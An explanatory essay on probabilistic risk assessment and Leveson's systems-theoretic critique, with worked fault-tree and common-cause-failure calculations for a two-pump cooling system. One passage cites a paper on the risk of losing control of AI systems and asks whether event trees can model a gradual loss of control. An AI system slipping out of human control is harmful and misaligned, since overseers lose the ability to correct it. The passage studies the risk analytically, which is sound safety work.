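# Defenses of probabilistic risk assessment and event-chain methods against the systems-theoretic critique

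## Fault trees, event trees and the systems-theoretic critique

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to list the accidents that a complex installation could have and estimate how often each would happen. They break each accident down into smaller events, estimate the probability of each event from operating records or expert judgement, and combine the probabilities. Engineers use PRA for nuclear reactors, spacecraft, chemical plants and oil platforms. Chemical and oil companies mostly call it quantitative risk assessment (QRA), and much of the nuclear industry outside the United States calls it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA).

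According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency once calculated a probability of mission success, found it unacceptably low, and avoided numerical risk analysis until after the loss of Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry took up PRA after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then published the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which became the leading manual on drawing fault trees.

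Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for more than two decades that these methods rest on an outdated idea of how accidents happen. She says they treat an accident as a chain of component failures, while many modern accidents happen when equipment, software and people all do what was asked of them. Risk analysts answer that PRA already covers, or could cover, much of what she says it omits. The dispute now extends to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as the software that recognises pedestrians for a driverless car.

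### Two pumps and a power supply

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event, called the top event, back to the combinations of causes that produce it. For example, the top event might be "no cooling water" in a plant whose emergency cooling system has two pumps, A and B. Either pump can move enough water alone, and both run on the same power supply. Each pump fails to run when needed with probability 0.001, and the power supply fails with probability 0.0001.

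The analyst asks what would directly cause the top event. Both pumps must deliver nothing, so under the top event goes, in standard notation, an AND gate, whose output occurs only if all its inputs occur. Pump A delivers nothing if it breaks down or if the power fails, so these causes go under an OR gate, whose output occurs if at least one input does. The same applies to pump B. "Pump A fails", "pump B fails" and "power supply fails" are the basic events, the causes at the bottom of the tree. The analyst gives each a probability and does not break it down further. The analyst chooses where to stop, and Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at the level of components for which failure data exist.

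It is tempting to multiply straight up the tree. Each pump's branch has a probability of about 0.0011, and 0.0011 × 0.0011 is roughly 0.0000012. That answer is wrong, because the power supply sits in both branches and a single failure of it stops both pumps. Analysts therefore first reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that together cause the top event. With A, B and P for the three basic events:

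(A or P) and (B or P) = (A and B) or (A and P) or (B and P) or P = (A and B) or P

The combinations of one pump with the power supply drop out, since P is enough by itself. Two minimal cut sets remain, {A, B} and {P}, and their probabilities add up:

0.001 × 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101, or about 0.0001

(The sum double-counts the case where both cut sets occur together, an error of about one part in a million here.) The result is about eighty times the careless estimate. The power supply accounts for 99 per cent of the total, so money would be much better spent on a second power supply than on a third pump, which would achieve almost nothing.

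The term 0.001 × 0.001 is correct only if the two pumps fail independently. The diagram includes one shared cause, the power supply, but may omit others, such as a mechanic putting the wrong oil in both pumps. Analysts call the failure of several redundant components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. They often allow for it with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. Vesely and colleagues instruct analysts to write any such dependence into the events under an AND gate, so that the second input reads "pump B fails, given that pump A has failed".

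The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* allows basic events to be human or software errors as well as hardware failures, and warns that a tree includes only the faults its analyst judges realistic. For the pumps, an analyst might add "operator leaves the intake valve shut" and take its probability from human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating the probability that people fail at a task in given conditions. An error of commission is a wrong action that makes matters worse, such as switching off a running pump, rather than the omission of a required action.

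The 1981 handbook also distinguishes failures from faults. If a drawbridge opens because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment, the event is a fault and belongs in the tree, even though the bridge has not failed. Vesely and colleagues call this a command fault, in which a component works properly but at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

In a functional failure, every component runs but the system does not do what is needed, as when both pumps run but the water is too warm to cool anything. Operating conditions are the situations in which a system is used and how often each occurs. Any measured failure rate depends on them, so a pump that fails once in a thousand starts with clean water may fail more often with silty water.

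### From the fault tree to a yearly frequency

The figure of 0.0001 is the probability that the cooling system fails when the plant needs it. How often the plant needs it is a separate matter, and for this analysts use an event tree, a diagram that works forward from an initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard to the possible outcomes. Suppose the plant's normal cooling stops once in ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. The tree then has one fork. Along one branch the emergency pumps run and the plant shuts down safely. Along the other they do not, and it overheats:

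0.1 per year × 0.000101 = 0.0000101 per year, or about 0.00001

That is one overheating in about 100,000 years. Real event trees branch many times. According to the entry *Top event* in the NRC's glossary, the systems that must keep a reactor safe after an initiating event are listed across the top of the event tree, and each is the starting point of a fault tree. In a PRA, the analyst repeats this for every initiating event on their list. For reactors, the NRC distinguishes three levels of result: how often the core is damaged, how often radioactive material escapes, and what harm follows.

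### The same pumps in STAMP and STPA

Leveson set out her alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In this model, losses come from inadequate control over a system's behaviour, whether or not anything fails. Its basic unit is the constraint, rather than the event used in fault trees. For the plant, one constraint would be that water must flow whenever there is heat to remove.

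Controllers enforce the constraints. A controller can be a person, a piece of software, a management team or a regulator. It issues commands and receives feedback about their effect. The controller also has what Leveson calls a process model, its picture of the state of the thing it controls. On this view, many accidents begin when the process model doesn't match the real state. Her slides *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024) give the example of an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw. The aircraft's software blocks the thrust reversers in flight as a safety measure. Because of hydroplaning and other factors, the software received feedback consistent with an aircraft still in the air, so it ignored the pilots' command to reverse thrust, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

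STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the four-step hazard analysis built on this model. An analyst searches a diagram of control loops for commands that could be dangerous and then for reasons someone or something might issue those commands.

The first step is to name losses and hazards. A loss here is an injured worker or a wrecked plant. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss, in this case a reactor vessel above its temperature limit.

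The next step is to draw the control structure. Suppose software starts pump A when the temperature rises, and an operator watches a panel and starts pump B if pump A is not running. The diagram places the operator above the software and the software above pump A, with a direct line from the operator to pump B. Commands run down the diagram, and feedback (a temperature reading and a "pump A running" light) runs back up. Plant management and the regulator go above the operator, with their own commands (procedures, budgets, inspections) and feedback.

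In the third step, the analyst checks each command for the four types of unsafe control action that Leveson recognises. The first is the absence of a command that safety requires, as when nobody starts pump B although pump A is delivering no water. The second is an unsafe command, as when the operator stops both pumps while the vessel is hot. The third is a safe command that comes too early or too late. The fourth is an action that ends too soon or goes on too long, as when the software shuts the pump down before the heat has gone.

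The last step is to identify causal scenarios, in this case reasons the operator might not start pump B. Another emergency may be taking up all the attention in the control room, or the temperature gauge may be out of calibration. The light may also be lit because pump A's motor has current, even though no water is moving. Leveson's *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees* (2024) analyzes a similar case, with two relief valves instead of two pumps, and identifies a software version of this last scenario. The program marks the first valve as open as soon as it has sent the command and reports this to the operator, who leaves the second valve shut.

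If the misleading light stays on whenever pump A fails, then pump B never starts, and {A} alone is a minimal cut set. The probability of losing cooling becomes 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011, about eleven times the earlier figure. A fault tree can therefore account for the wiring once an analyst knows about it, and much of the dispute is over which method would lead the analyst to discover it.

STPA does not produce a number that can be compared with 0.00001 a year. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson defines risk by the power of the controls to enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability and severity of failures. In her FAQ slides, she warns against simply attaching numbers to STPA scenarios.

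### Seven claims against PRA

Leveson first objects to event chains themselves, whether or not anyone assigns them probabilities. Her example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. Nobody disputes that a pilot asked for clearance for an approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that would link the request to the typing of R, ranging from a pilot who did not check the new course, to charts and a computer that used different identifiers for the same beacon, to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. All seven are plausible, and the choice among them may reflect the investigator more than the accident. The investigator must also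 choose where the chain starts, since one can always add an earlier event.

Describing an accident as a chain of failures also suggests that the remedy is to make the parts more reliable or to duplicate them. Leveson's more specific charges, seven in all (the numbering is not hers), are spread over the 2004 paper, the 2011 book, the 2024 slides and the 2026 paper.

Leveson's first claim is that PRA treats component failures as independent and random. Her main example is the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, where a release of methyl isocyanate in December 1984 killed at least 2,000 people. The vent scrubber, flare tower, water sprays, refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of action at the same time. If five safeguards were each unavailable one day in a hundred, independently of one another, all five would be unavailable together one day in ten billion. Leveson thinks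 an analyst would most likely have assumed independence and dismissed the scenario, although the outages had common causes in engineering and management decisions. This is conjecture, and she does not cite an actual PRA for Bhopal. She makes the same complaint about initiating events. Analysts of an offshore platform may treat failures of the foundation, supporting structure and deck as mutually exclusive initiating events, when a tight budget could have led to poor material in all three.

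The second claim is that PRA leaves out design errors, and therefore the accidents in which no component fails. The 2004 paper retells an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Leveson notes that every component had worked as specified and that more reliable components would not have helped.

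Her other case for this claim does involve a PRA. An Air Force system had two relief valves, the second as a backup for the operator to open if the first stayed shut. One day the first valve stayed shut, but the panel showed it open because the indicator circuit registered power at the valve, not its position. The operator therefore did not open the backup, and the system exploded. According to Leveson, an extensive PRA had correctly assigned a low probability to both valves failing together but had left out the possibility of a wiring error, for which no probability was available. She adds that an analyst who had spotted the error should have had it corrected instead of quantifying it.

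The third claim is that PRA has no sound way to include software. Software does not wear out. Leveson holds that it leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. Most such losses stem from requirements that rest on wrong or incomplete assumptions about the plant or overlook a state it could get into. A failure probability does not describe these flaws or the unsafe behaviour that results. In the 2004 paper, Leveson calls fault trees with a box labelled "Software Fails" useless and misleading, arguing that software is a design and it is unclear what it would mean for a design to fail.

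The fourth claim is that PRA misdescribes operators. Analysts usually define human error as a departure from a prescribed sequence of actions. But operators hardly ever follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear control rooms, so an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident. Studies that Leveson cites found these departures quite rational given the workload and the time available. Operators who once worked valves by hand now supervise automation, and their errors often come from confusion about the system's state rather than from random slips. Leveson expects artificial intelligence in process control to make all of these problems worse.

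The fifth claim is that PRA leaves out management and organisation. Leveson's example is again Bhopal, where the refrigeration unit was off because the company wanted to save money. The chemical was then stored at nearly 20 °C, although the prescribed maximum was 5 °C. Managers raised the alarm threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C, stopped the logging of tank temperatures, and halved the maintenance and operating staff. No single decision made the plant dangerous, and Leveson concludes that if a worker had not left out a safety disk while washing pipes that night, something else would have set off an accident. Following the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, she argues that major accidents normally develop through this kind of slow drift under cost pressure. She is unimpressed by attempts to include management in the trees. In the 1970s a researcher named Johnson built a fault tree for management oversight,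 but in her judgement it ended up as a general checklist of several hundred questions, including whether top executives showed vigorous personal concern for safety.

The sixth claim is that the numbers are unreliable. In her 2024 slides, Leveson reports two scientific evaluations of PRA, one from the 1980s and one from 2002, in which results varied by three to four orders of magnitude. For the plant with two pumps, three orders of magnitude is the difference between one overheating in 100,000 years and one in 100 years. On the same slide, she writes that every accident she has seen had a PRA which showed that it could not happen. She does not identify the evaluations or the accidents there, so readers cannot check either statement from the slide alone. In the 2011 book, she argues that failure data come from older systems, whose design and management may differ from those of the system under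 study. Where no data exist, she says, analysts either leave the factor out or make up a number. In her FAQ slides, she asks whether a bad number is worse than none and suggests ranking hazards by how much engineers can control or mitigate them.

The seventh claim is that extending PRA will not solve these problems. In 2004 Leveson called attempts to extend it to software, management and complex human decisions disappointing, and the approach a dead end. Twenty years later she wrote in her slides that there was no way to extend the traditional methods because their assumptions do not fit today's systems, and in 2026 she wrote that no attempt to add software to them had succeeded in practice. STAMP still includes component failures as one kind of cause among several, and Leveson presents it as an extension of the old assumptions about accidents, not a rejection of them. But she rejects the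 idea that the older tools can be extended in the same way, and risk analysts who have spent their careers trying to extend them disagree with her most directly on this point.

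## Replies by risk analysts and what they concede

Two replies set out the analysts' case. Bill Vesely, lead author of the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook*, wrote one with two colleagues in 2002 to answer a retired army officer. George Apostolakis, a professor at MIT, wrote the other in 2003 to answer citizens' groups, newspapers and sceptics in general. Neither reply names Leveson, and both came out before her 2004 paper on STAMP. Their arguments still bear on hers, because these critics' complaints overlap with hers and the officer took two of his points from her 1995 book *Safeware*.

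### Crawford's attack and the 2002 letter

The officer was Jack Crawford, who had spent 17 years assessing the safety of weapons when he published *What's Wrong with the Numbers?* (2001). The lowest probability analysts had shown him was 1 in 10⁴⁴, for a mine's fuze going off early. In another case, a design team wanted to reuse an electromechanical device that had an excellent record elsewhere. After pages of calculation, the team predicted 9.116 mechanical failures per billion operating hours. In a test of four devices, two broke within their first hour of combined running time, each in a way the analysis had not considered.

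Crawford's best-known example was the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. The pre-launch estimate put the chance of success at 98.5 per cent, but the rocket exploded after 40 seconds, and the inquiry did not report any component departing from its design. He drew on *Safeware* for the accident at the computer-controlled chemical reactor and for the remark that analysts ignore management errors because they cannot measure them. He wanted to keep PRA for comparing designs and finding weak points, but give up the claim that its numbers are probabilities of future events.

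Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), in *From Our Readers*, granted his main factual point. They wrote that most PRAs model only failure to operate, in which too few components run, and leave out functional failures, such as an air conditioner that runs without cooling the control room or a booster rocket that fires with too little thrust to reach orbit. But analysts can model functional failures too, and in many nuclear PRAs they do. They choose a measure of performance (flow, pressure, response time), work out how it depends on conditions in the plant, and compare it with what the situation requires. Some nuclear studies cover steam that stops a pump from moving water, or the forces on a valve that must close under accident pressures.

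According to the letter, a PRA limited to failure to operate is sound for a system that has already worked in service, or for a copy of one. For a new system, the analyst must state which kind of failure the study covers. Vesely and his co-authors therefore blame Crawford's examples on poor communication of assumptions rather than on the method. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it concedes a lot. By their own rule, an estimate for a new rocket's maiden flight means little unless someone has also modelled whether the design will work. A performance model of the chemical reactor would have helped only if the analyst had thought to ask what happens if the computer holds the cooling valve in place just after the catalyst goes in.

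They also dismissed Crawford's accidents as conjecture without a statistical basis, since one failure is little evidence about a probability. This objection has merit for Ariane 5, because a rocket with a 98.5 per cent chance of success still has a 1.5 per cent chance of failing on its first flight. It does not hold for the electromechanical device, whose predicted rate of 9.116 failures per billion hours implies a chance of about 4 in 10¹⁷ of two or more failures in one hour. The letter recommends reporting ranges instead of single values, and says that the range often spans a factor of ten or more where knowledge is limited. The device's observed failure rate was more than a hundred million times the predicted one. Crawford picked the case because the prediction was so bad, so it cannot show how common such errors are, but it does refute that prediction.

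Crawford had called beta factors arbitrary. According to the letter, analysts estimate them from recorded cases in which several components failed together, and the NRC had built databases for this purpose. The letter also corrects a misreading of "random", a word Leveson uses in her own criticism. In reliability work, a random failure still has a cause, and "random" means only that a probability distribution fits the pattern of failure times.

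Vesely and colleagues concede that PRAs generally contain no explicit model of management. Its effects enter implicitly if the analyst uses failure data from the plant itself. If managers at the plant with two pumps cut maintenance, the pumps would break more often, and the extra failures would appear in the plant's records, but only some time after the decision. Equipment that seldom runs also produces few records. The records also omit safeguards that managers switch off on purpose, like the refrigeration unit at Bhopal.

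Vesely and his co-authors reply in the letter that changes of this kind invalidate the PRA's assumptions, so the PRA no longer applies until someone restores the assumptions or revises the study. They say that the NRC reviews nuclear plants for such changes. Much of the defence therefore depends on inspection, because a company that nobody inspects in this way can keep quoting the old risk estimate.

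### Apostolakis and the four gaps

Apostolakis makes a more modest claim for the method in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003; published in a journal in 2004). He writes that responsible organisations never decide on PRA results alone. Their decisions are "risk-informed, not risk-based", meaning that engineers keep traditional requirements such as redundancy, safety margins and testing, and add the PRA's findings to them. He also insists that independent experts review every study before anyone uses it.

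His case for PRA rests mostly on examples of what it found. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that severe core damage would occur once every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, far more often than nuclear engineers had supposed, and identified a route by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. For the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units, engineers had examined possible failures one by one and listed 106 scenarios as critical. A PRA attributed 99 per cent of the risk to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the list. At Tooele in Utah, analysts studied a chemical weapons incinerator during its construction. They found that vapour could collect and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace, and the project added a vent.

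This is decent evidence that PRA finds hazards that older methods miss, but it doesn't show whether STPA would have found the same hazards or more.

Apostolakis then names four things that PRA handles badly or not at all. One is human error during an accident, especially errors of commission. He considers the methods adequate for routine work such as maintenance, and notes that the NRC was funding research on errors during accidents. He adds that PRAs leave out the improvised actions crews sometimes take to save a plant, which makes the estimated risk too high.

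Software is another gap. Apostolakis credits his colleagues with not rushing to adopt the many published models that treat a program as a black box and assign it a failure rate based on dubious assumptions. Research at the time aimed to understand how software could fail, not to estimate how likely it was to fail. He is more pessimistic about safety culture, saying that PRAs do not include its influence on crews and may never do so. The last gap is errors in design and manufacture, especially in equipment that must work under the unusual conditions of an accident.

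These admissions cover much of Leveson's list, but the two sides disagree about what to do about the problems. Apostolakis leaves software to traditional methods, such as extensive testing and using several different programs for the same job. Leveson, however, traces most software losses to wrong requirements, and different programs written to the same wrong requirement will share the fault. For example, if two independent teams had been told to make the batch reactor's software freeze the controls after any alarm, both programs would have frozen the cooling valve.

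For design errors, he cites an NRC study of the breaches of design requirements that nuclear plants reported in 1998, which found that only 1 per cent had any safety significance. This is encouraging, but only about the errors that people find. A miswired indicator like the one in Leveson's relief-valve case would not be counted until somebody noticed it.

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) object in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that Apostolakis's defence relies on separating good risk assessments from bad ones, and that reviewing them is itself "a black art". They believe that risk assessment, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but they searched the literature and found very little evidence either way.

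In *PRA*, Ali Mosleh (2014) asked whether users of PRA get what they think they are getting. Mosleh is an insider, the lead author of the NRC's 1998 guidelines on common-cause failure. He had asked the same question at a conference in Helsinki in 2012, and the NRC's course slides *Challenges for NPP PRA* summarise his answer. He credited PRA with exposing many weaknesses that designers had not known about or had thought unimportant. But he also described a fire at the H. B. Robinson nuclear plant in March 2010. A cable with no vital function failed, as did a breaker, and the reactor shut down. More equipment then malfunctioned and the operators misjudged the situation, which could have led to a loss of reactor coolant through the pump seals. Their simulator training had not matched how the plant behaved, and their written procedure was deficient.

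Mosleh worried that analysts would have screened out these events early on as too improbable to matter. He added that current methods did not easily capture some important features of the accident. Leveson could have used the same example, but Mosleh wanted better causal models, more simulation and regular use of lessons from accidents to improve the method, all of which extend PRA instead of replacing it.

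Similar criticism within the field dates back to at least 1978. The NRC slides list a review committee's complaints that year about the Reactor Safety Study, including its treatment of common-cause failure, its handling of operators' ability to adapt, and its overly narrow error bounds. Leveson's critics can fairly say that analysts knew about these problems long before STAMP, though she can reply that human error and common-cause failure still appear on the field's lists of unsolved problems decades later.

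### Ladkin and Leveson on the word "cause"

Peter Ladkin, who works on accident analysis at the University of Bielefeld, defended his own method of investigating accidents, Why-Because Analysis, rather than PRA. Leveson had called Why-Because Analysis a "chain of events model", so her case against event chains applied to it too. The two argued on a mailing list in October 2013, and Leveson quoted his objection at length in *The bomb again* (2013) before answering it.

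Ladkin's method uses a counterfactual test, which he traces to the philosopher David Hume, under which one thing is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. He complained that Leveson had announced a new conception of causality with STAMP although the old one had served science well for centuries, and asked why she had not picked a different word. His example was a derailment at Brühl in Germany. Analysts who applied STAMP to it found that the railway's chain of command lacked feedback loops, and STAMP at the time classed their absence as a causal factor. The railway could answer that it had run that way for over a century with few such accidents. The counterfactual test would require analysts to show that the train would have stayed on the track if the loops had existed.

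Leveson replied that engineering had changed a great deal in 250 years, and that computers needed new concepts just as steam engines had needed thermodynamics. She added that STAMP was not really new, since it applied systems theory to safety.

Her answer conflates two claims. The first is that modern accidents have more kinds of causes, such as flawed requirements and misleading displays. Ladkin can accept this without changing his definition. In the plant with two pumps, the operator would have started pump B if the light had shown whether water was moving, so the light's design counts as a cause under the counterfactual test even though nothing in the light broke. The second is that inadequate control is a cause in some further sense. That claim would need a separate argument, because the age of Hume's definition does not support it.

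Ladkin's test also has a difficulty, which Bhopal illustrates. If Leveson is right that something else would have set off an accident there anyway, the missing safety disk was a cause of the release that night but made little difference to whether the plant would eventually have an accident. Whether an accident would eventually happen matters more for prevention, and the state of the plant's controls explains that better than any single event does.

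In *Component Reliability and System Safety*, Ladkin (2018) returned to the label "chain of events model" and wrote that his graphs are almost never chains. He said they contain states and processes as well as events, and describe an accident instead of modelling it. Leveson's objection to single-file chains therefore does not apply to them, but her objection that investigators choose where to stop does. Ladkin more or less agrees with the second objection. He calls the stopping rule decisive and says researchers have studied it less than other parts of the analysis.

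### Diagrams, careful studies and ordinary practice

Whether Leveson is attacking a strawman depends on which of three things she is criticizing: what analysts can express in the diagrams, what they do in careful PRAs, or what they do in ordinary practice. The table considers four of her charges under each reading, using the two replies of 2002 and 2003 for its description of careful practice.

| Charge | What the diagrams can express | Careful PRAs | Ordinary practice |
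|---|---|---|---|
| PRA assumes independent failures | Any dependence that the analyst writes in | Include beta factors or similar models | Many analyses assume independence |
| PRA misses accidents without a component failure | Command faults and functional failures | Include some functional failures, as in many nuclear studies | Most PRAs model only failure to operate |
| PRA cannot deal with software | A software event, though its probability may mean little | Leave software to testing and diverse programs | "Software Fails" boxes, by Leveson's account |
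| PRA leaves out management | Management decisions as events, if someone can estimate them | Reflect management only through the plant's own failure data | No trace of it where the data come from other plants |

The critique is mostly wrong as a claim about the diagrams. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a paper on the danger of losing control of AI systems, repeats it in this strong form, arguing that event trees trace bad outcomes to failures of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. An event tree does have to start from a triggering event, but it doesn't have to trace the outcome to a failed part. For example, a fork can represent whether the cooling water removes enough heat, and the water can fail to do so while every pump runs.

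The NRC defines PRA as any risk assessment that expresses likelihood as probability, with or without fault trees and event trees. On that definition, Leveson's claim that nobody can extend PRA is very hard to sustain, because almost any new technique that yields a probability would count as PRA. But this defence has little practical value, because a plant manager can't use the definition to judge a particular study.

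The critique is much stronger as a claim about ordinary practice. Karl Fleming reviewed the state of PRA for the NRC in 2003 and, according to the NRC slides, found studies of limited scope, gaps within that scope, and a lack of uncertainty analysis. A year earlier, the Vesely letter had called any PRA that reports only a single value inadequate. Fleming studied the American nuclear industry, which had more experience with PRA than almost anyone, so practice elsewhere was unlikely to be better.

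Both sides gain by switching between judging PRA as companies practice it and judging the method itself. Poor practice is a reason to do PRA better, but it does not establish Leveson's claim that the method is a dead end. She needs to show limits that careful analysts cannot overcome, and the concessions on software and safety culture support that case better than any number of bad studies. Defenders cannot answer a complaint about what companies do by pointing to what a good analyst could do.

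In her 2024 slides, Leveson lists "Failures of components must be independent" as a limitation of PRA. Taken literally, this is false. Analysts find the minimal cut sets by logic, without using probabilities. To calculate the probability of the cut set {A, B}, they follow the 1981 handbook's rule for dependence and multiply the probability that pump A fails by the probability that pump B fails given that A has failed. If the failures are independent, the second probability is the ordinary 0.001. If instead one pump failure in ten also disabled the other pump, it would be about 0.1 and the product about 0.0001, a hundred times higher than with independent failures. According to the 2002 letter, most good PRAs include such dependence. Researchers are still adding to the tools for modelling it, and *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) generalises a framework for fault trees whose basic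 events depend on one another.

A milder version of the charge remains. Leveson, in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), wrote that there is "usually an assumption of independence" and that shared causes are often not considered. Vesely and his co-authors agree that many statistical analyses assume independence. However, Leveson was writing about risk matrices, grids on which engineers rate each failure by severity and likelihood, and her examples were a Black Hawk helicopter and a naval vessel. A PRA is a different tool, so flaws in a risk matrix are not evidence against it.

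The letter also leaves part of her Bhopal example unanswered. Beta factors apply to redundant components, such as two pumps of the same make, but the safeguards at Bhopal were different machines with different jobs. To capture what linked their outages, an analyst would have had to add the engineering and management decisions to the tree as a shared cause and estimate their probability.

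## Redundant equipment that fails together: common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers assumed that failures were independent well before anyone carried out a PRA of a reactor. They designed each plant to withstand a fixed list of "design basis accidents". The risk of anything worse seemed negligible because it would require several independent systems and barriers to fail after the same initiating event. Karl Fleming recounts this history in the NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003). He credits the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 with refuting this view, since its estimate of core damage was unexpectedly high. The study also found that small coolant leaks mattered much more than breaks in large pipes. Leveson's claim that PRA treats failures as independent describes the older approach better than it describes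 PRA.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown the problem in practice in March 1975, a few months before the final study appeared. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks where electrical cables passed through a wall, and the flame set light to the foam seal. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 lost its emergency core cooling systems, even though the pumps themselves were intact, because cables for equipment that was meant to be redundant ran through the same space. Operators used other pumps to keep the core covered with water.

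The Reactor Safety Study estimated the effect of shared causes crudely. Where it had no data, it often took the geometric mean of two extremes. For the plant with two pumps, the extremes are 0.000001 if the pumps fail independently and 0.001 if pump B always fails when pump A does, which gives about 0.00003. That figure uses no data on pumps failing together, and the 1978 review committee had reason to complain about it. According to Fleming's NRC review, analysts developed better methods for common-cause failure between 1975 and 1992. They also brought fires and earthquakes into PRA in that period, and floods that start inside the plant somewhat later.

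### Shared causes that an analyst can name

An analyst who can name a shared cause adds it to the fault tree as a basic event, as with the power supply in the two-pump example. This requires only accurate drawings of the plant, not a special theory of dependence.

Shared location works the same way, so if both pumps stand in one room, "fire in the pump room" appears under both gates. Browns Ferry showed that knowing where the pumps are isn't enough, because a fire two rooms away can stop both of them if their cables run through that room. The analyst has to trace every cable, pipe and duct through the building and identify what else runs beside it. This takes a lot of work, and a fault tree can look complete even if nobody has done it.

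Other shared causes are too numerous or too obscure to draw one at a time. The same mechanic may put the wrong oil in both pumps, the manufacturer may have supplied both with bearings from one bad batch, or both may be serviced using a maintenance procedure that contains a mistake. Analysts cover these causes with a single parameter, which must exclude any cause they have already drawn so that they don't count it twice.

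### The beta factor

The simplest such parameter is the beta factor. Let Q be the probability that a pump fails when needed, and let β be the fraction of its failures that also disable its partner. The analyst splits Q into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. The shared part becomes a new basic event, C, which stops both pumps. If A and B now stand only for the independent failures, then:

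(A or C) and (B or C) = (A and B) or C

The probability that both pumps fail is therefore:

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

With Q = 0.001 and a beta factor of 0.05:

0.00095 × 0.00095 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000009 + 0.00005, or about 0.000051

This is about fifty times the 0.000001 calculated for independent failures, and shared causes account for 98 per cent of it. If the company bought pumps that failed a tenth as often, the beta-factor model predicts that the probability of both failing would fall only about tenfold, because the term βQ shrinks in proportion to Q. If failures were independent, that probability would fall a hundredfold.

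Adding the probability that the power supply fails gives 0.000051 + 0.0001 = 0.000151 for the loss of emergency cooling, half as much again as before. This changes the case for spending money on a second power supply. On the earlier figures, a second supply would have cut the probability about a hundredfold, from 0.000101 to about 0.000001. With the beta factor included, it cuts the probability threefold at best, from 0.000151 to 0.000051. The better a plant's designers have dealt with the shared causes they know about, the more the result depends on the beta factor, which represents any others.

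### Three or more pumps

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component in the group. This assumption makes no difference for two pumps, since a cause that disables more than one disables both. It can be wrong for three pumps, because the wrong oil might reach only two of them. Under the beta-factor model, adding a third pump lowers the probability of losing all the pumps only slightly, from 0.000051 to 0.00005.

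The alpha-factor model keeps the cases apart. Each alpha factor is the fraction of failure events in a group that involve a given number of components. Take some invented records for groups of three pumps, covering a million demands on individual pumps, or about 333,000 demands on a whole group. In 950 events one pump failed alone, in 16 events two pumps failed together, and in 6 events all three did. That makes 972 events, so the alpha factors are:

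α₁ = 950/972 = 0.977, α₂ = 16/972 = 0.016, α₃ = 6/972 = 0.006

The records contain 950 + 32 + 18 = 1,000 pump failures, so Q is again 0.001. Fifty of those failures happened along with another, so the beta factor is again 0.05. The probability that one shared cause stops all three pumps is 6 in 333,000, or about 0.000018. An analyst who has only Q and the alpha factors gets the same answer from:

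3α₃Q / (α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃)

The divisor is the average number of pumps lost per event. Each time the plant calls on the group, the expected number of pump failures is 3Q, and dividing this by the average gives the expected number of events. Multiplying by α₃, the share of events in which all three pumps fail, gives the expected number of those events.

| Model | All three pumps fail | At least two of the three fail |
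|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.000000001 | 0.000003 |
| Beta factor | 0.00005 | 0.000053 |
| Alpha factors | 0.000018 | 0.000069 |

The beta-factor model overstates the danger almost threefold if the plant needs only one working pump. If the plant needs two, the model understates the danger because it omits causes that stop exactly two pumps. Both errors are much smaller than the error from assuming that the pumps fail independently, which understates the probability of losing all three by a factor of 18,000.

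### Where the parameters come from

A single plant can't measure its own beta factor. If engineers test the two pumps once a month, they should expect to see a joint failure about once in 20,000 months, or roughly 1,700 years. Analysts therefore have to pool the records of many plants, which the NRC has organised for the American industry.

Mosleh's 1998 guidelines for the NRC describe how to build the models. Analysts first decide which components belong in a common-cause group, usually similar ones with the same mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The data come from the NRC's common-cause database. To build it, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' failure reports for events in which several components failed from a shared cause, and code them in a standard form that analysts can use to estimate the models' parameters. The NRC has published estimates for use in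 the PRAs of American plants.

Crawford's complaint that beta factors are arbitrary therefore doesn't hold for these plants, though the factors still involve judgement. Analysts must decide whether to count an event in which one pump has failed and the other still runs but shows the same damage, and they must draw the boundaries of the groups. The NRC has warned that uncertainty about the groups, and about failures that cross from one reactor unit to another, could lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure, a kind of error that critics of PRA seldom mention.

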